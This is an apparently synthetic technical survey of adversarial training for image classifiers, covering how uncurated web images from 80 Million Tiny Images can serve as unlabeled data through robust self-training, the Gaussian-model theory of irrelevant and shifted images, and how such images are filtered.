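# Uncurated web images as unlabeled data for adversarial training

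## Adversarial training and the need for extra images

Adversarial training trains image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. During training, an attack alters each picture to cause a mistake, and the classifier learns from the altered version. The method has withstood attempts to break it better than most other defenses, but it needs far more images than ordinary training. In 2019, several research groups independently found that the extra images do not need human labels. Unlabeled images are plentiful on the web. This raises the question of whether uncurated images, which nobody has selected or looked at, can replace images that people chose for the task. Many uncurated images differ in style from those the classifier will face, and many show nothing it is meant to recognize.

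### Training against the worst small change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong class. Researchers limit the size of these changes, most often with an ℓ∞ limit, under which no number in the image may change by more than ε. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each number independently by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. Some experiments instead use an ℓ2 limit, which caps the Euclidean length of the whole change.

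Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work builds on, a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and θ the network's adjustable weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability, and 𝔼 is the average over images. The inner maximum finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum finds the weights that keep the average loss low under those perturbations. If training could bring this expression close to zero, no attack within the limit would work.

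Finding the exact inner maximum is computationally intractable in general, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is slightly misleading, since the procedure climbs.) PGD starts from a random point within the limit. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, moves every value a fixed step η up or down according to the gradient's sign, pulls anything outside the limit back to the edge, and repeats:

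$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{(k)}, y)\Big)$$

Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, then updated the weights on the resulting image as if it were an ordinary training image. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training.

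Adversarial training has been tested on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under an attack of a given type and size. The adversarially trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack.

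### One term needs labels, the other does not

Under attack, a classifier may misclassify an image that it would get wrong anyway, or one that it would get right but that lies so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change moves it across. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls the first kind of error natural error and the second boundary error, and writes robust error as their exact sum. It also gives a toy example of a trade-off between the two, in which two classes alternate along a line in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can change its answer on all of them. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, but no attack can change its answer.

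From this sum they built a training method called TRADES. In the form that Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use for many classes, its loss is

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

where p_θ(· | x) is the network's probability for each class given image x, and D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they come apart. The first term is a classification term: it rewards the right answer on the unaltered image. The second is a stability term, which penalizes the network if its answer changes anywhere within the limit. The weight β, which Carmon and colleagues set to 6, balances the two.

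The label y appears only in the classification term, so the stability term can use any image, labeled or not.

This matters because most of the robust error comes from the attack rather than from ordinary misclassification. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) shows this with the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a robust error of 54% on CIFAR-10. About 13 of those percentage points come from images the network misclassifies without an attack, and the other 41 come from images it classifies correctly until they are attacked.

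### Why the shortage seems to be one of images

The same network was close to 100% robust on its 50,000 training images but less than half as robust on new ones.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the gap during training. Training for longer rarely hurts in ordinary training. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, robust error, the share of test images misclassified under attack, fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while error on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, robust error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5% with perturbations limited to 4/255. With early stopping, which keeps the network from the point in training where it performed best,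 plain adversarial training matched the published result of TRADES (43.2% against 43.4% error). However, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used early stopping for both methods and still found TRADES about a percentage point better.

A gap between training and test error may come from too few images or from a network that is too flexible, in which case a penalty on large weights might be enough. Rice and colleagues tried the standard remedies on a smaller network whose best error with plain early stopping was 46.7%. Penalizing the weights, masking out patches of the images and blending pairs of images never got the error below 46.3%, even at the best point in each run. Adding 500,000 images labeled by a classifier brought it to 40.2%, also at the best point. Late in training, the error with the extra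 images fluctuated from epoch to epoch and averaged 47.1%, no better than early stopping alone, so the gain depends on choosing when to stop.

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues found that their network overfitted without extra images but not with 500,000 of them. With early stopping, it reached 54.1% robust accuracy without the extra images and 62.5% with them, against the same PGD attack at 8/255. Masking out patches of the existing images instead reached only 51.2%. New images evidently supplied something that altered copies of existing ones could not. This fits a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, for a simple statistical model, robust classification can require far more examples than ordinary classification.

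### Robust self-training and unsupervised adversarial training

If images are short and labels matter little, the obvious course is to let a machine do the labeling. Carmon and colleagues call their version robust self-training. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, with no attacks, on the labeled images.
2. Run it over the unlabeled images and record its answer for each. These answers are the pseudo-labels.
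3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets together, minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;w\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$$

where the x̃ are the m extra images, the ỹ their pseudo-labels, and w a weight that lets the trainer trust the extra images less.

Unlike the final network, the first one only has to label unaltered images correctly, which ordinary training already does well. The labeler Carmon and colleagues used was right on 96.0% of CIFAR-10 test images. They had ten times as many extra images as labeled ones and drew half of each training batch from each set, which amounts to w = 0.1. When they used the same extra images and pseudo-labels but left the attacks out of the last step, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 96.4%, but robust accuracy was zero. Extra data therefore improves robustness only when the network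 trains against perturbations of it.

Uesato and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method in the same year and called it unsupervised adversarial training. Their fixed-target variant uses pseudo-labels exactly as above. The one difference is that it asks the network to give the pseudo-label on the attacked image, as Mądry and colleagues do, where Carmon and colleagues use the TRADES loss:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \; -\log p_\theta\big(\hat y(x)\mid x'\big)$$

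Their online-target variant dispenses with pseudo-labels. On an unlabeled image it applies only a stability term, comparing the network's answer on the attacked image with its own current answer on the unaltered one:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

The hat on the first θ marks a frozen copy of the weights, so training can change the prediction on the attacked image but not the target. With neither frozen weights nor pseudo-labels, the network learned to give every class the same probability on all the unlabeled images, which is perfectly stable but useless. A third variant, UAT++, adds the two losses and outperformed either one alone in the paper's experiments.

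The choice between fixed and online targets could matter a good deal for uncurated images. A fixed target assigns a definite class to every picture, including pictures that belong to no class, while an online target only requires consistent predictions, which might make it safer for web data. However, when Carmon and colleagues tested a label-free loss of this type on their 500,000 images, they got 56.5% robust accuracy, against 62.5% with pseudo-labels and the same architecture. They suspect that the pseudo-labels were accurate enough to give the network a direct signal, and that a robust network's own predictions make poor training targets because its clean accuracy is never very high. Pseudo-labels therefore carry useful information, even though most of the error lies in stability, and an image with a meaningless pseudo-label may be harmful.

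### Three image collections

Nearly all the early experiments use the same few datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. It has about 73,000 core training images and another 531,000 that are easier to read.

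The third collection, 80 Million Tiny Images (80M-TI), comes from the web. Its makers entered 75,062 words into image search engines and shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels, which produced 79,302,017 color images that no person had checked. CIFAR-10 is a small subset of this collection that people checked and labeled by hand. 80M-TI is therefore a convenient source of extra images for CIFAR-10, and perhaps an unusually favorable one, because the extra images and the test images came from the same searches and were shrunk in the same way. Someone who collects images for a new task will seldom have a source that fits so well.

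### From curated to uncurated

Curated and uncurated are the ends of a scale, and experiments that sound alike can sit at quite different places on it.

The most curated unlabeled data comes from benchmarks whose labels researchers have removed. People had already selected these images for the task. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Training on the core images alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the 531,000 other images with pseudo-labels gave 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels gave 86.4%. Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and used 32,000 more without labels. They reached 54.1%, compared with 55.5% with full labels. On these benchmarks, human labels for the extra images improved robust accuracy by about a point. These experiments cannot show whether human selection matters more than labels, because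 people had selected all the images.

The next kind of unlabeled data is a web collection from which a classifier has picked the promising images. Both groups got their best-known results with such data, each drawing up to 500,000 images from 80M-TI. Uesato and colleagues describe their images as uncurated, which is fair in that nobody looked through them one by one. But the classifier that ranked them had learned from the hand-labeled images of CIFAR-10, so human judgment about what a CIFAR-10 image should look like still indirectly shaped the set.

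Without the classifier, the set contains every image returned by a search for a word such as "frog" or "deer". In a random sample of images whose search words also occur in CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues found that the word was only weakly related to what the image showed. A random sample of the whole collection is the least curated option, and most of its images show none of the ten classes.

The relevant fraction, written α, is the share of the extra images that show one of the task's classes. It tends to fall along this scale, but it misses some problems with web images. The people who labeled CIFAR-10 were told to reject line drawings and pictures with more than one instance of the object. A line drawing of a frog still counts as relevant because it shows one of the classes, and a classifier may well label it correctly, but it is doubtful whether stability around drawings helps with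 photographs. This is distribution shift, a difference between the extra images and the task's images that can remain even when the classes are the same. SVHN's extra images are a mild case, since they show the same digits in easier pictures.

A photograph of a teapot may match the style of CIFAR-10 photographs, but it is an out-of-class image, so none of the ten labels is correct. The labeling classifier must still pick one, and the last step of robust self-training then trains the new network to predict that wrong label even under attack. Drawings of CIFAR-10 objects have the opposite problem, because they belong to the right classes but differ in style. Uesato and colleagues call both problems distribution shift. That is reasonable for web data, where the two are mixed, but it makes results hard to interpret. If robust accuracy drops as more web images are added, either the drawings or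 the teapots could be the cause. The remedies differ, since filtering by class would remove the teapots but keep the drawings.

The questions are therefore how uncurated the extra images can be before they stop helping, and which of the two faults causes this.

### Comparing results under different attacks

Studies answer that question by comparing robust accuracies, which are often a few points apart. A measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. Because an attack may miss some perturbations that would fool the network, each figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high.

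Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that plain PGD can make a network look much more robust than it is. One weakness is its fixed step size. Another is the usual loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. In one CIFAR-10 network, this happened for almost every pixel value. Dividing that network's raw scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, made the attack work again.

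Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four fixed attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients but works on a different principle, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, 13 lost over ten points of robust accuracy. They proposed it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. It soon became the common standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that relies on AutoAttack, already covered more than 120 defended networks.

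Most of the 2019 work on extra images predates AutoAttack, so its reported robust accuracies may be too high. The best network of Uesato and colleagues reached 63.65% accuracy against a simple 20-step attack, 61.10% against PGD with more steps and many restarts, and 56.30% against MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that tries each wrong class in turn. The accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' network fell from 62.5% under their own PGD attack to 59.53% under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues tested a network trained with a different loss, MART, and its accuracy fell from 71.08% under a 20-step PGD attack to 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

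A stronger attack can change how networks compare, because some lose more accuracy than others. Uesato and colleagues compared a network trained with 200,000 web images against a TRADES network of the same depth trained without them. The network trained with web images led by 5.1 points under the simple attack, but by only 0.8 under MultiTargeted.

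## What statistical theory says about irrelevant and shifted images

Web images can show the wrong class or have the wrong style, and a small mathematical model with two classes treats these faults separately. In this model, irrelevant images without any structure increase the number of images that self-training needs, while a shift in the style of the relevant images limits robust accuracy no matter how many images there are.

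### A model with a gap between clean and robust accuracy

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used the model to find out how many more examples robust classification needs than ordinary classification. An image in it is just a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z$$

Here y is the class, +1 or −1 with equal probability, μ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know, and z is noise made up of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Images of one class scatter around μ and images of the other around −μ. The length of μ is √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise level σ is much larger, so the class can be determined only by combining the entries of an image.

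A linear classifier has one weight for each number, collected in a vector θ, and answers with the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx. The strongest attack moves every number by ε in whichever direction hurts. If φ is the angle between θ and the true mean μ, the classifier's margin of safety, counted in standard deviations of the noise, is

$$\text{clean margin} = \frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\cos\varphi, \qquad \text{robust margin} \ge \frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,(\cos\varphi-\epsilon)$$

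The right-hand relation is an equality when all the weights have the same magnitude. A margin of 1 gives an error rate of 16%, and a margin of 3 gives about 0.1%. Because √d/σ is large, a classifier does well on unaltered images once cos φ is slightly above zero. It needs cos φ above ε to be sure of resisting attacks.

The simplest way to learn θ is to multiply each labeled example by its label and average the results. The signal then adds up while the noise partly cancels, and with n examples

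$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}$$

When d = 3,072 (as in a CIFAR-10 image), σ = 7.4, ε = 0.25 and every entry of μ is 1, a classifier learned from one labeled example typically gets about 84% of unaltered images right, but only 31% of attacked ones. With ten examples, the figures are 99.8% and 92%. This ε is relative to the entries of μ, so it is not comparable to 8/255.

The gap widens as d grows. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when σ is at most a suitable constant times d^{1/4}, a single labeled example gives at most 1% clean error with high probability, while the averaging rule reaches 1% robust error with a constant times ε²√d examples. They also proved that no other method can do much better. At the upper end of that noise range, any learning algorithm given fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of about one half, which is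 no better than always giving the same answer. So few examples provide too little information about μ. The best estimate of each entry is smaller than ε, so an attacker who may move each number by ε can cancel everything learned from the examples.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. As they trained on larger subsets of SVHN, clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did.

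Carmon and colleagues rescaled the model so that learning a classifier with at most one-third error takes n₀ labeled examples instead of one. This sets the noise variance to σ² = √(n₀d). Robustness then requires on the order of ε²√(n₀d) examples, which is larger than n₀ by a factor of ε²√(d/n₀).

### How self-training closes the gap

In the model, self-training needs only those n₀ labels. It averages the labeled examples into a first classifier, uses that classifier to give each of m unlabeled images a pseudo-label ỹ, and then averages again, this time over the pseudo-labeled images alone. Since each unlabeled image is its true class times μ plus noise, the final weight vector splits into two parts:

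$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i \tilde x_i = \gamma\,\mu \;+\; \frac{\sigma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i z_i, \qquad \gamma=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i y_i$$

The number γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. If a third of them are wrong, γ is 1/3. Wrong labels therefore shorten the copy of μ without turning it, and a classifier that answers with a sign is indifferent to the length of its weight vector. The noise part has a length of about σ√(d/m), which shrinks as m grows. Together they give

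$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma^2+\sigma^2/m}}$$

This is the formula for labeled examples with γ²m in place of n, so m pseudo-labeled images are as useful as γ²m labeled ones. If the rule carried over to CIFAR-10, where the labeling network of Carmon and colleagues was right 96% of the time, γ would be 0.92, and using pseudo-labels instead of true labels would reduce the value of the extra images by about 15%. That is consistent with the results on SVHN, where true labels made only a small difference.

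The noise in an image influences its pseudo-label, since the first classifier may have assigned +1 because of that noise. Noise that is correlated with the labels does not average out. Carmon and colleagues dealt with this by choosing coordinates so that one axis lies along the first classifier's weight vector. Only the noise along that axis affects the pseudo-label, so the noise on the other d − 1 axes is independent of the label and averages out. The noise that remains along the classifier's axis is small compared with √d, the length of μ.

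Their Theorem 2 shows that with n₀ labeled images and at least 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabeled images, the expected robust error is at most 0.1%. If every image is labeled, 4ε²√(n₀d) images are enough. The unlabeled requirement is 72 times larger for any d, and much of that gap comes from a loose bound in the proof, which assumes only that γ is at least 1/6.

Uesato and colleagues proved a similar theorem for a single labeled example and 256ε²√d unlabeled ones, for all but the smallest attacks. They assumed noise at least 32 times weaker than Carmon and colleagues did for n₀ = 1, so their first classifier is already more than 99% accurate. They handled the dependence between noise and labels with a cruder bound, which holds for every possible pattern of pseudo-labels at once. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) also concluded, using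 the same model, that robust classification becomes almost as easy as ordinary classification with enough unlabeled data.

### What irrelevant images cost

All three results assume that the unlabeled images come from the same two classes as the labeled ones. Carmon and colleagues relaxed this in an appendix. Only a fraction α of the m images now follows the model, and the rest are pure noise with no μ in them. The first classifier labels the noise images too, and the final average includes them:

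$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\gamma\,\mu \;+\; \frac{\sigma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i z_i$$

Here γ is calculated only from the labels of the relevant images. The signal is multiplied by α, but the noise is unchanged because an irrelevant image contributes as much noise as a relevant one. The m images are now equivalent to α²γ²m labeled ones. To compensate for a smaller α, the total number of images must grow in proportion to 1/α², and the number of relevant images in proportion to 1/α.

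Suppose that 500,000 images are enough when all of them are relevant.

| Relevant fraction α | Total images needed | Relevant images among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.8 | 781,000 | 625,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 million | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 50 million | 5 million |

If a fifth of the images are irrelevant, the problem is minor, but if nine tenths are, matching 500,000 relevant images would take most of 80M-TI. Under the same assumption, using all 79 million images in 80M-TI without a filter would match that number only if at least 8% of them showed the right classes.

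Theorem 3 of Carmon and colleagues makes the rule precise with upper and lower bounds. A total of 288ε²√(n₀d)/α² images is enough for a robust error of 0.1%. For some μ (they use the vector whose entries are all 1), a total below a smaller constant times ε²√(n₀d)/α² leaves the robust error at about one half. The 1/α² factor therefore comes from self-training itself rather than from a loose proof. The theorem requires α²√(d/n₀) to be large, so for a fixed number of dimensions it does not cover arbitrarily small α.

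The lower bound applies to self-training that treats all the extra images alike, so it would not apply to a method that could recognize the irrelevant ones. A perfect filter applied to the 50 million images in the last row would leave 5 million relevant ones, ten times as many as the task needs. In general, perfect filtering multiplies the effective size of a collection by 1/α, so it helps most when the fraction of relevant images is smallest.

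The formula also gives a stopping rule for an imperfect filter that ranks images from most to least promising. Suppose the images chosen so far have relevant fraction α, and the next small batch has relevant fraction β. Adding the batch raises α²m only if β is more than α/2. If 80% of the images chosen so far are relevant, adding the next batch helps only if more than 40% of it is relevant. Below that threshold, adding images makes the classifier worse, even though some of them are relevant. Carmon and colleagues also varied the relevance of the extra images on CIFAR-10, which tests the formula.

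### Shifted images and the limit they set

Now suppose that every unlabeled image belongs to one of the two classes but comes from a different source, where the classes scatter around v and −v instead of μ and −μ. By the same algebra, the classifier is γv plus noise. As the number of images grows, the noise disappears and the classifier points along v, but the angle between v and μ doesn't shrink.

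If v and μ have the same length, self-training on unlimited shifted images still resists attack when the cosine of the angle between them is above ε. For ε = 0.25, this allows a large shift, up to 75 degrees. Clean accuracy tolerates even larger shifts because it only needs a cosine above zero, so a bad shift can ruin robust accuracy while clean accuracy stays good.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, proved a guarantee for a much wider family of models. In theirs, a nonlinear function may turn the Gaussian vectors into images, the classifier may work on nonlinear features of the images, and the unlabeled classes may differ in size. They measure the shift by how far the class centers have moved, compared with the distance between them:

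$$d_\nu=\frac{\max_{i=1,2}\,\|\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i\|}{\|\tilde\mu_2-\tilde\mu_1\|}$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centers of the labeled classes, and μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ are the centers of the unlabeled ones. If d_ν stays below some constant no larger than 1/4, a fixed number of labels and on the order of ε²√d·log d unlabeled images are enough to reduce the robust error to 1%. Up to logarithmic factors, this number of unlabeled images matches the number of labeled examples that Schmidt and colleagues showed to be necessary.

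In the simple symmetric model, rotating the class centers without changing their length gives a d_ν equal to the sine of half the angle, so even the most generous constant, 1/4, allows a rotation of only 29 degrees. With the same constant, the centers can move closer together or further apart without rotating if the scale factor is between 2/3 and 2. The condition is stricter than the symmetric model needs, partly because the theorem covers many other cases and partly because d_ν counts harmless changes of scale as shift. It is also hard to check in practice, because one would have to know the class centers of the unlabeled images, in the right features, before having any labels for them.

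Deng and colleagues also state a converse in their Theorem 5, that the worst shift with d_ν of at least 1/2 leaves a robust error of at least 49%. The printed proof appears to have a gap. It sets v at exactly a right angle to μ and shows that the final weight vector points almost along μ, the best possible direction for the original images. It then gets an error of one half by testing the classifier on the shifted images instead. The conclusion still holds in high dimensions if v is almost but not quite at a right angle to μ, with entries of equal size and a cosine below ε. A good first classifier then still sorts the shifted images consistently, self-training converges to v, and the attack succeeds on nearly every image.

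### Can shifted images be better than matching ones?

Deng and colleagues' Theorem 4 seems to show that shifted images can even be preferable to matching ones. The labeled classes have means ±μ, where every entry of μ is 2ε, and the shifted classes have means ±μ̃, where every entry of μ̃ is ε. In the limit of many dimensions and images, the classifier trained on shifted images has a robust error no higher than the one trained on matching images.

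An attacker can push each entry of the mean μ toward zero by ε, so the most robust classifier points along this reduced vector rather than along μ itself. If the shifted images happen to have the reduced vector as their mean, self-training on them finds the most robust direction, while self-training on matching images finds a slightly less robust one.

In the theorem's example, however, the two directions are the same. A vector of 2ε's and a vector of ε's both point along the all-ones vector, and only the direction matters to the classifier, so the inequality becomes an equality in the limit. With a limited number of images, the shifted ones should do worse, because they have half the signal with the same noise and self-training would need at least four times as many of them. But the paper's simulation of this example found a lower error with shifted images at every attack size from 0.1 to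 1. The limiting argument cannot explain that difference, so it must come from some other detail of the simulation.

Shifted data can have a true advantage only if the entries of μ are unequal. If half of them are barely above ε and the other half are 2ε, an attacker can erase the weak half almost completely, so any weight on it is wasted. Training on shifted images that lack the weak half makes the classifier ignore it, which widens the robust margin by about 12% in the limit. This advantage depends on the shift weakening features that an attacker could erase anyway, and collecting images by web search does not make such a shift likely.

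The example also shows that d_ν is a crude warning of harm. Its value there is exactly 1/2, which is outside the range where Deng and colleagues guarantee success and inside the range where they prove that the worst case fails. But this shift does no harm in the limit, because it moves the centers without changing their direction.

In another theorem, Deng and colleagues show that unlabeled images can help even when they are very different from the labeled ones. They assume that only k of the d numbers carry information about the class, and that these are the same k in both sources, although their weights may differ greatly. In their example, eyes and ears help to distinguish breeds of both cats and dogs. The learner uses the unlabeled images only to find out which k numbers matter, then trains on the labeled images with the other numbers removed. The number of labels needed for robustness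 drops from order √d to order √k, leaving aside logarithms and ε. Lee and colleagues built a feature model for the harder case of images that belong to no class.

### Overlapping classes and plentiful labels

These theorems apply when the classes are far apart and labels are scarce relative to the number of dimensions. Later work shows that unlabeled images help less when either condition fails.

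*Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Movasaghinia et al., 2023) drops the requirement that the classes be well separated. Its method uses unlabeled images, which may come from a slightly shifted distribution, to keep the decision boundary out of regions where images are dense. The method beats training on n labeled images alone once the number of unlabeled images reaches the order of n²/d, where d is the number of values in each image. For 50,000 labeled images of 3,072 values each, that is about 800,000 unlabeled images, ignoring the unknown constant.

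However, it can take many unlabeled examples to replace a few labeled ones. For ordinary error without an attack, a learner with on the order of d/η labels and d/η⁶ unlabeled examples does as well as one with d/η² labels, where d is the dimension and η is the permitted excess error. If η is 0.1 and the constants are ignored, a million unlabeled examples per dimension replace 90 labeled ones.

*Unlabeled Data Help* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) analyzes what the best possible method could achieve in the worst case, with and without an attacker. In this analysis, the excess error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labeled examples, and plain unlabeled examples improve the constant but not the rate. The much more hopeful result of Carmon and colleagues applies to a different regime. Xing and colleagues assume that the number of dimensions is small even compared with the cube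 root of n. For CIFAR-10, the number of dimensions is 3,072 and the cube root of n is about 37, so its shortage of examples looks more like the one that Carmon and colleagues describe.

In the analysis by Xing and colleagues, unlabeled examples improved the rate when each came with extra attributes related to the class. The search word attached to a web image might serve as such an attribute, though a noisy one.

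### Where the model departs from image classifiers

The most serious mismatch is that the Gaussian model involves no adversarial training. Its final classifier is a plain average computed without attacks, and it is robust because, as Carmon and colleagues point out, any sufficiently accurate classifier in this model is also robust. Their own networks, however, were accurate but not robust at all after self-training without attacks. The theory therefore explains why more images help to estimate the right direction, but not how a network learns from attacked images, let alone ones with meaningless labels.

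The size of the gap also depends on the data and the type of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second model, in which every number is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But an attacker who can change each number only slightly cannot turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that first rounds every number to the nearer of the two values undoes the attack, and the gap disappears. They based this model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples that networks needed on MNIST. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) summarizes their conclusion that the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution. There is no such easy fix for color photographs, but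 they do not necessarily follow the Gaussian formula either.

With two classes, every wrong label is the opposite of the right one, and such errors only shorten the weight vector. If a ten-class network mistakes cats for dogs but never for trucks, its errors follow a pattern and could rotate the decision boundary instead.

The same problem affects irrelevant images, and this case is the most relevant to web data. Carmon and colleagues model an irrelevant image as pure noise, which the first classifier labels +1 or −1 about equally often. They note that the result would be similar if the irrelevant images had their own mean, provided it was nearly perpendicular to μ, as a random vector would be. In this model, pure noise can only dilute the useful data. For real networks, however, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues found in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) that even random, unrealistic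 images can improve robustness.

Real out-of-class images have structure. Teapots resemble one another, and a classifier that takes one for a ship will probably take most of them for ships. To put this into the model, let the irrelevant images have the mean u and let the first classifier give nearly all of them the label +1. Then

$$\theta_{\text{final}} \approx \alpha\gamma\,\mu + (1-\alpha)\,u + \text{noise}$$

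Adding images shrinks the noise but not the term with u, so consistently mislabeled images act like a shift. If the other labels are accurate and u is as long as μ and almost at a right angle to it, the cosine between the final weights and μ levels off at about 0.7 when half the images are relevant and at little more than 0.1 when a tenth are. In the second case, an attack with ε = 0.25 succeeds however large the collection grows. The 1/α² rule is therefore optimistic for web images that the labeling classifier consistently mislabels. Collecting more of them does not help, so the trainer has to remove them or stop assigning them a class.

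## How usable images are picked from a web collection

Both 2019 groups used a classifier to pick promising images from 80M-TI. The main difference is that only one filter also used the search word that had produced each image.

### A classifier with an eleventh class

Carmon and colleagues ignored search words when selecting images. They trained a network to sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They used the CIFAR-10 training images as examples of the ten classes. For the eleventh, they drew a million images at random from the 78.7 million whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10. Each training batch held equal numbers of images from the two sources, but each image of the eleventh class counted a tenth as much as the others, so all eleven classes had about the same influence.

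They then checked how well the network could tell 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images from 10,000 new web images, and it was right 93.8% of the time. This accuracy fell late in training, so they kept an earlier version of the network. They ran it on the 65.8 million images left after they removed anything close to a test image. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 images the network most confidently assigned to it.

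Without the ranking, 93.8% accuracy would be far too low. If the network erred equally often on both sources, it would misclassify 6.2% of the collection, or about 4 million images, as CIFAR-10 images. Keeping only the most confident 500,000, about one in 130 images in the collection, avoids most of these errors. The accuracy also measures how well the network recognizes an image's source, not its content. For example, a photograph of a ship that was found under an unrelated search word counts as an error if the network classifies it as a ship.

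### Search words first, then a classifier

Like the makers of CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific, to list the kinds of object that fall under each class name. About 2 million images had a search word on these lists. They then used an ordinary ten-class network, trained on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% accurate on its test images, to estimate the probability that each image belonged to the class of its search word. They dropped images that scored 0.5 or lower, ranked the rest, and kept the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class, which gave them sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 images.

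This network has no class for everything else, which limits what its probabilities mean. It computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to all ten class scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a class's probability measures how much better it fits the image than the other nine do, not whether it fits at all. A picture of a lily pad may get a high probability for "frog" because it looks even less like a truck or any of the other classes.

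The search word partly makes up for this, because an image is kept as a frog only if it came from a search for frogs and the classifier also labels it a frog. Search words are weak evidence of what an image shows, but they still help if they are wrong on different images than the classifier is.

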